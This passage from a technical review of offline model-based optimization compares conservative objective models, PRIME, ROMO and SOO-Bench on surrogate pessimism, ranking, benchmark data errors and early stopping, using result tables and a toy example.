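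On Hopper, the COM's median of 0.375 may not be a collapse, because the 1.0 it is compared with may be wrong. *ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores in the Hopper dataset don't match the benchmark's evaluation of the same controllers. It traced the mismatch to an evaluator that expected normalized designs but received unnormalized ones when the dataset was made. Some controllers with high recorded scores get only mediocre ones when evaluated again, so the best visible controller might itself score well below 1.0.

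If the 2021 experiments used the same data, all the methods learned from faulty scores on this task. Comparing the COM's 0.375 with the ordinary network's 0.092 would still be fair, because both methods had the same data and evaluator.

The ordinary search took four times as many steps as the COM search, which is the main weakness of the best-of-128 scores and also affects the medians. Without medians from an ordinary search stopped at step 50, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the penalty.

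### Predictions at the wrong level but in a useful order

A surrogate can be far too pessimistic without being flat. *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, which introduced PRIME, gives an example in a plot of predicted against simulated latency. For designs found with an ordinary surrogate, many predictions were much too low, as expected when a search exploits the model's errors.

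For designs found with PRIME, every prediction was too high. Some were between 14,000 and 16,000 milliseconds, although real latencies in the data were on the order of 1,000. The researchers also had to limit predictions to 10,000 during training, because the penalty could otherwise push them to infinity. (The plotted values exceed this limit, which the paper doesn't explain.)

Designs with lower predicted latency tended to be faster in the simulator than designs with predictions of 14,000 to 16,000, so the surrogate could still separate faster designs from slower ones even though its latency values were wrong. The plot covers only designs that PRIME's search found, and the researchers give no rank correlation for them, so it supports a rough ordering but not a precise ranking among the best.

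For searches that compare predicted values, the theory of Qian and colleagues includes the condition that the surrogate be accurate at the designs the search visits. PRIME's surrogate was wrong by a factor of ten or more at some of these designs, and the search still succeeded. Accurate values may therefore be sufficient, but they are not necessary, because a firefly search depends only on which of two designs has the lower prediction. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* uses the same fact by training a surrogate only to rank designs, and reports better results than twenty existing methods.

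Gradient ascent on a COM depends on the slope of the predictions as well as their ranking. Halving every prediction leaves a firefly search unchanged but halves the length of each gradient step. PRIME's plots therefore show that a strong penalty can preserve a useful ranking of designs, but not that a COM keeps enough slope for gradient ascent.

PRIME chooses its penalty weights by rank correlation, which doesn't detect flattening either. The result also depends on which designs are held out. PRIME tests three ways of holding them out, and the table gives the resulting latencies in milliseconds.

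| Application | Held out best 20% (PRIME's usual choice) | Held out worst 20% | Held out best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-RNN Enc | 130.67 | 135.71 | 137.45 |
| M6 | 131.46 | 142.68 | 131.46 |
| MobileNetEdge | 298.50 | 286.53 | 273.30 |

No choice was best for all three applications. The differences reached 9%, which is as large as some of PRIME's advantages over online search.

The same paper also tests COMs on three accelerator tasks outside their original benchmark, where COM designs were 1.10 to 1.49 times as fast as designs from an ordinary surrogate. The ordinary surrogate's designs already beat the best training design on all three tasks, so the penalty did not have to prevent a fall below the starting level. It still led to faster designs, far ahead of the training data. On MobileNetV2, for example, the COM design took 251.58 ms, compared with 374.52 ms for the ordinary surrogate's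 design and 410.83 ms for the best training design. Keeping the search near its starting point could not produce this result, so it is some of the best evidence that the penalty can improve the surrogate's ranking of new designs.

### When the search starts from poor designs

If flattening is part of how a COM works, it should do the most harm when the search has far to go. Chen and colleagues studied such problems, where the environment fixes part of the design. For example, the operator of a mobile phone network may be able to adjust how base stations share their load but not the tilt of their antennas. The best designs in the dataset may not fit the fixed conditions, so the search has to start from mediocre ones.

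Chen and colleagues argue that too much conservatism is a minor problem when the search starts from the best designs, because the search may only miss some better solutions. A search that starts from a poor design must cross unfamiliar regions to reach good designs, and predictions that are too low along the way can trap it.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with the Hartmann function, a standard test function with several peaks and, here, three input variables. They sampled 12,000 points, removed the 1,000 best and the 1,000 worst, and trained on the rest. They held one variable fixed during each search. Searches on the ordinary surrogate usually climbed to the nearest peak, even if a higher one existed. Searches on the COM often stopped where the true function had no peak. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty had lowered some predictions too far and so created false peaks in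 the surrogate.

The table gives mean true scores on the ROMO paper's four tasks, each on its own scale. ROMO looks up similar known designs and uses their scores to support its predictions. It keeps a COM-style constraint, but compares the surrogate's average prediction with the lookup model's instead of running gradient ascent to find inputs to penalize.

| Task | Starting designs | Ordinary gradient ascent | COM | ROMO |
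|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann | 0.120 | 0.995 | 1.127 | 1.823 |
| Base station load balancing | 82.0 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Hopper Controller | 143.8 | 288.3 | 285.1 | 291.9 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.077 | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The COM beat ordinary gradient ascent only on Hartmann, the task used to illustrate the COM's false peaks. It scored slightly lower on the other three tasks, though on Hopper the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. These results don't show that the penalty usually traps the search, but they also show no general benefit from it.

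True scores did not collapse under the ordinary surrogate here, even though the search took 250 steps on the last three tasks. One likely reason is that a search from a poor design moves towards better designs already in the dataset, so the surrogate's slope is more reliable for much of the way. The toy problem shows the same pattern. Starting from x = −1, forty steps on the ordinary line reach x = 1, where the true score is 1. The bent surrogate's left slope is only 0.65, so the same search ends at x = 0.30.

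ROMO's lead on Hartmann doesn't show how much pessimism helps, because ROMO also has a second network and uses the scores of similar designs when it makes predictions. A version with only the lookup network did badly there, with a mean of 0.738 or 1.135 depending on how it weighted the similar designs.

### Measuring stability, and stopping early

In *SOO-Bench*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that offline optimization should aim to stay above the dataset's best score throughout the search, and that Design-Bench can hardly measure this. Their benchmark has tasks from satellites, materials science, structural mechanics and car manufacturing, each with differently distributed datasets, and an indicator of stability that measures how reliably a method surpasses its dataset.

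This goal requires more than a level curve. The bent toy surrogate would keep the true score level at 1 but never surpass the best data point. A COM that behaved this way would look stable in a plot of true score against steps and still fail the *SOO-Bench* test. A method that improved for ten steps and then collapsed would also fail, even if its best score looked impressive.

The remaining comparison is with an ordinary surrogate stopped early by a rule that uses only the dataset. A simple rule of this kind would stop each search when its prediction has risen by τ, the same rise that the COM constraint allows on average. In the toy problem with τ = 0.5, three approaches give these results from x = 1:

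| Method | Search ends at | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary line, stopped after a predicted rise of 0.5 | x = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Straight line with the penalty, 40 steps | x = 2 | −2 |
| Bent surrogate with the penalty, 40 steps | x = 1 | 1 |

Stopping early works better than the penalty when the surrogate can only flatten, because a design has to move farther along a flatter line to gain the same predicted rise. The penalty works better when the surrogate bends in the right place. Neural networks can flatten or bend, so only an experiment could show which method works better on real tasks.

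Neither the COM paper nor *ROMO* reports this test. The ordinary searches in their comparisons ran for a fixed 200 or 250 steps, ran until they converged, or stopped at a point that the researchers could identify only from the true scores.
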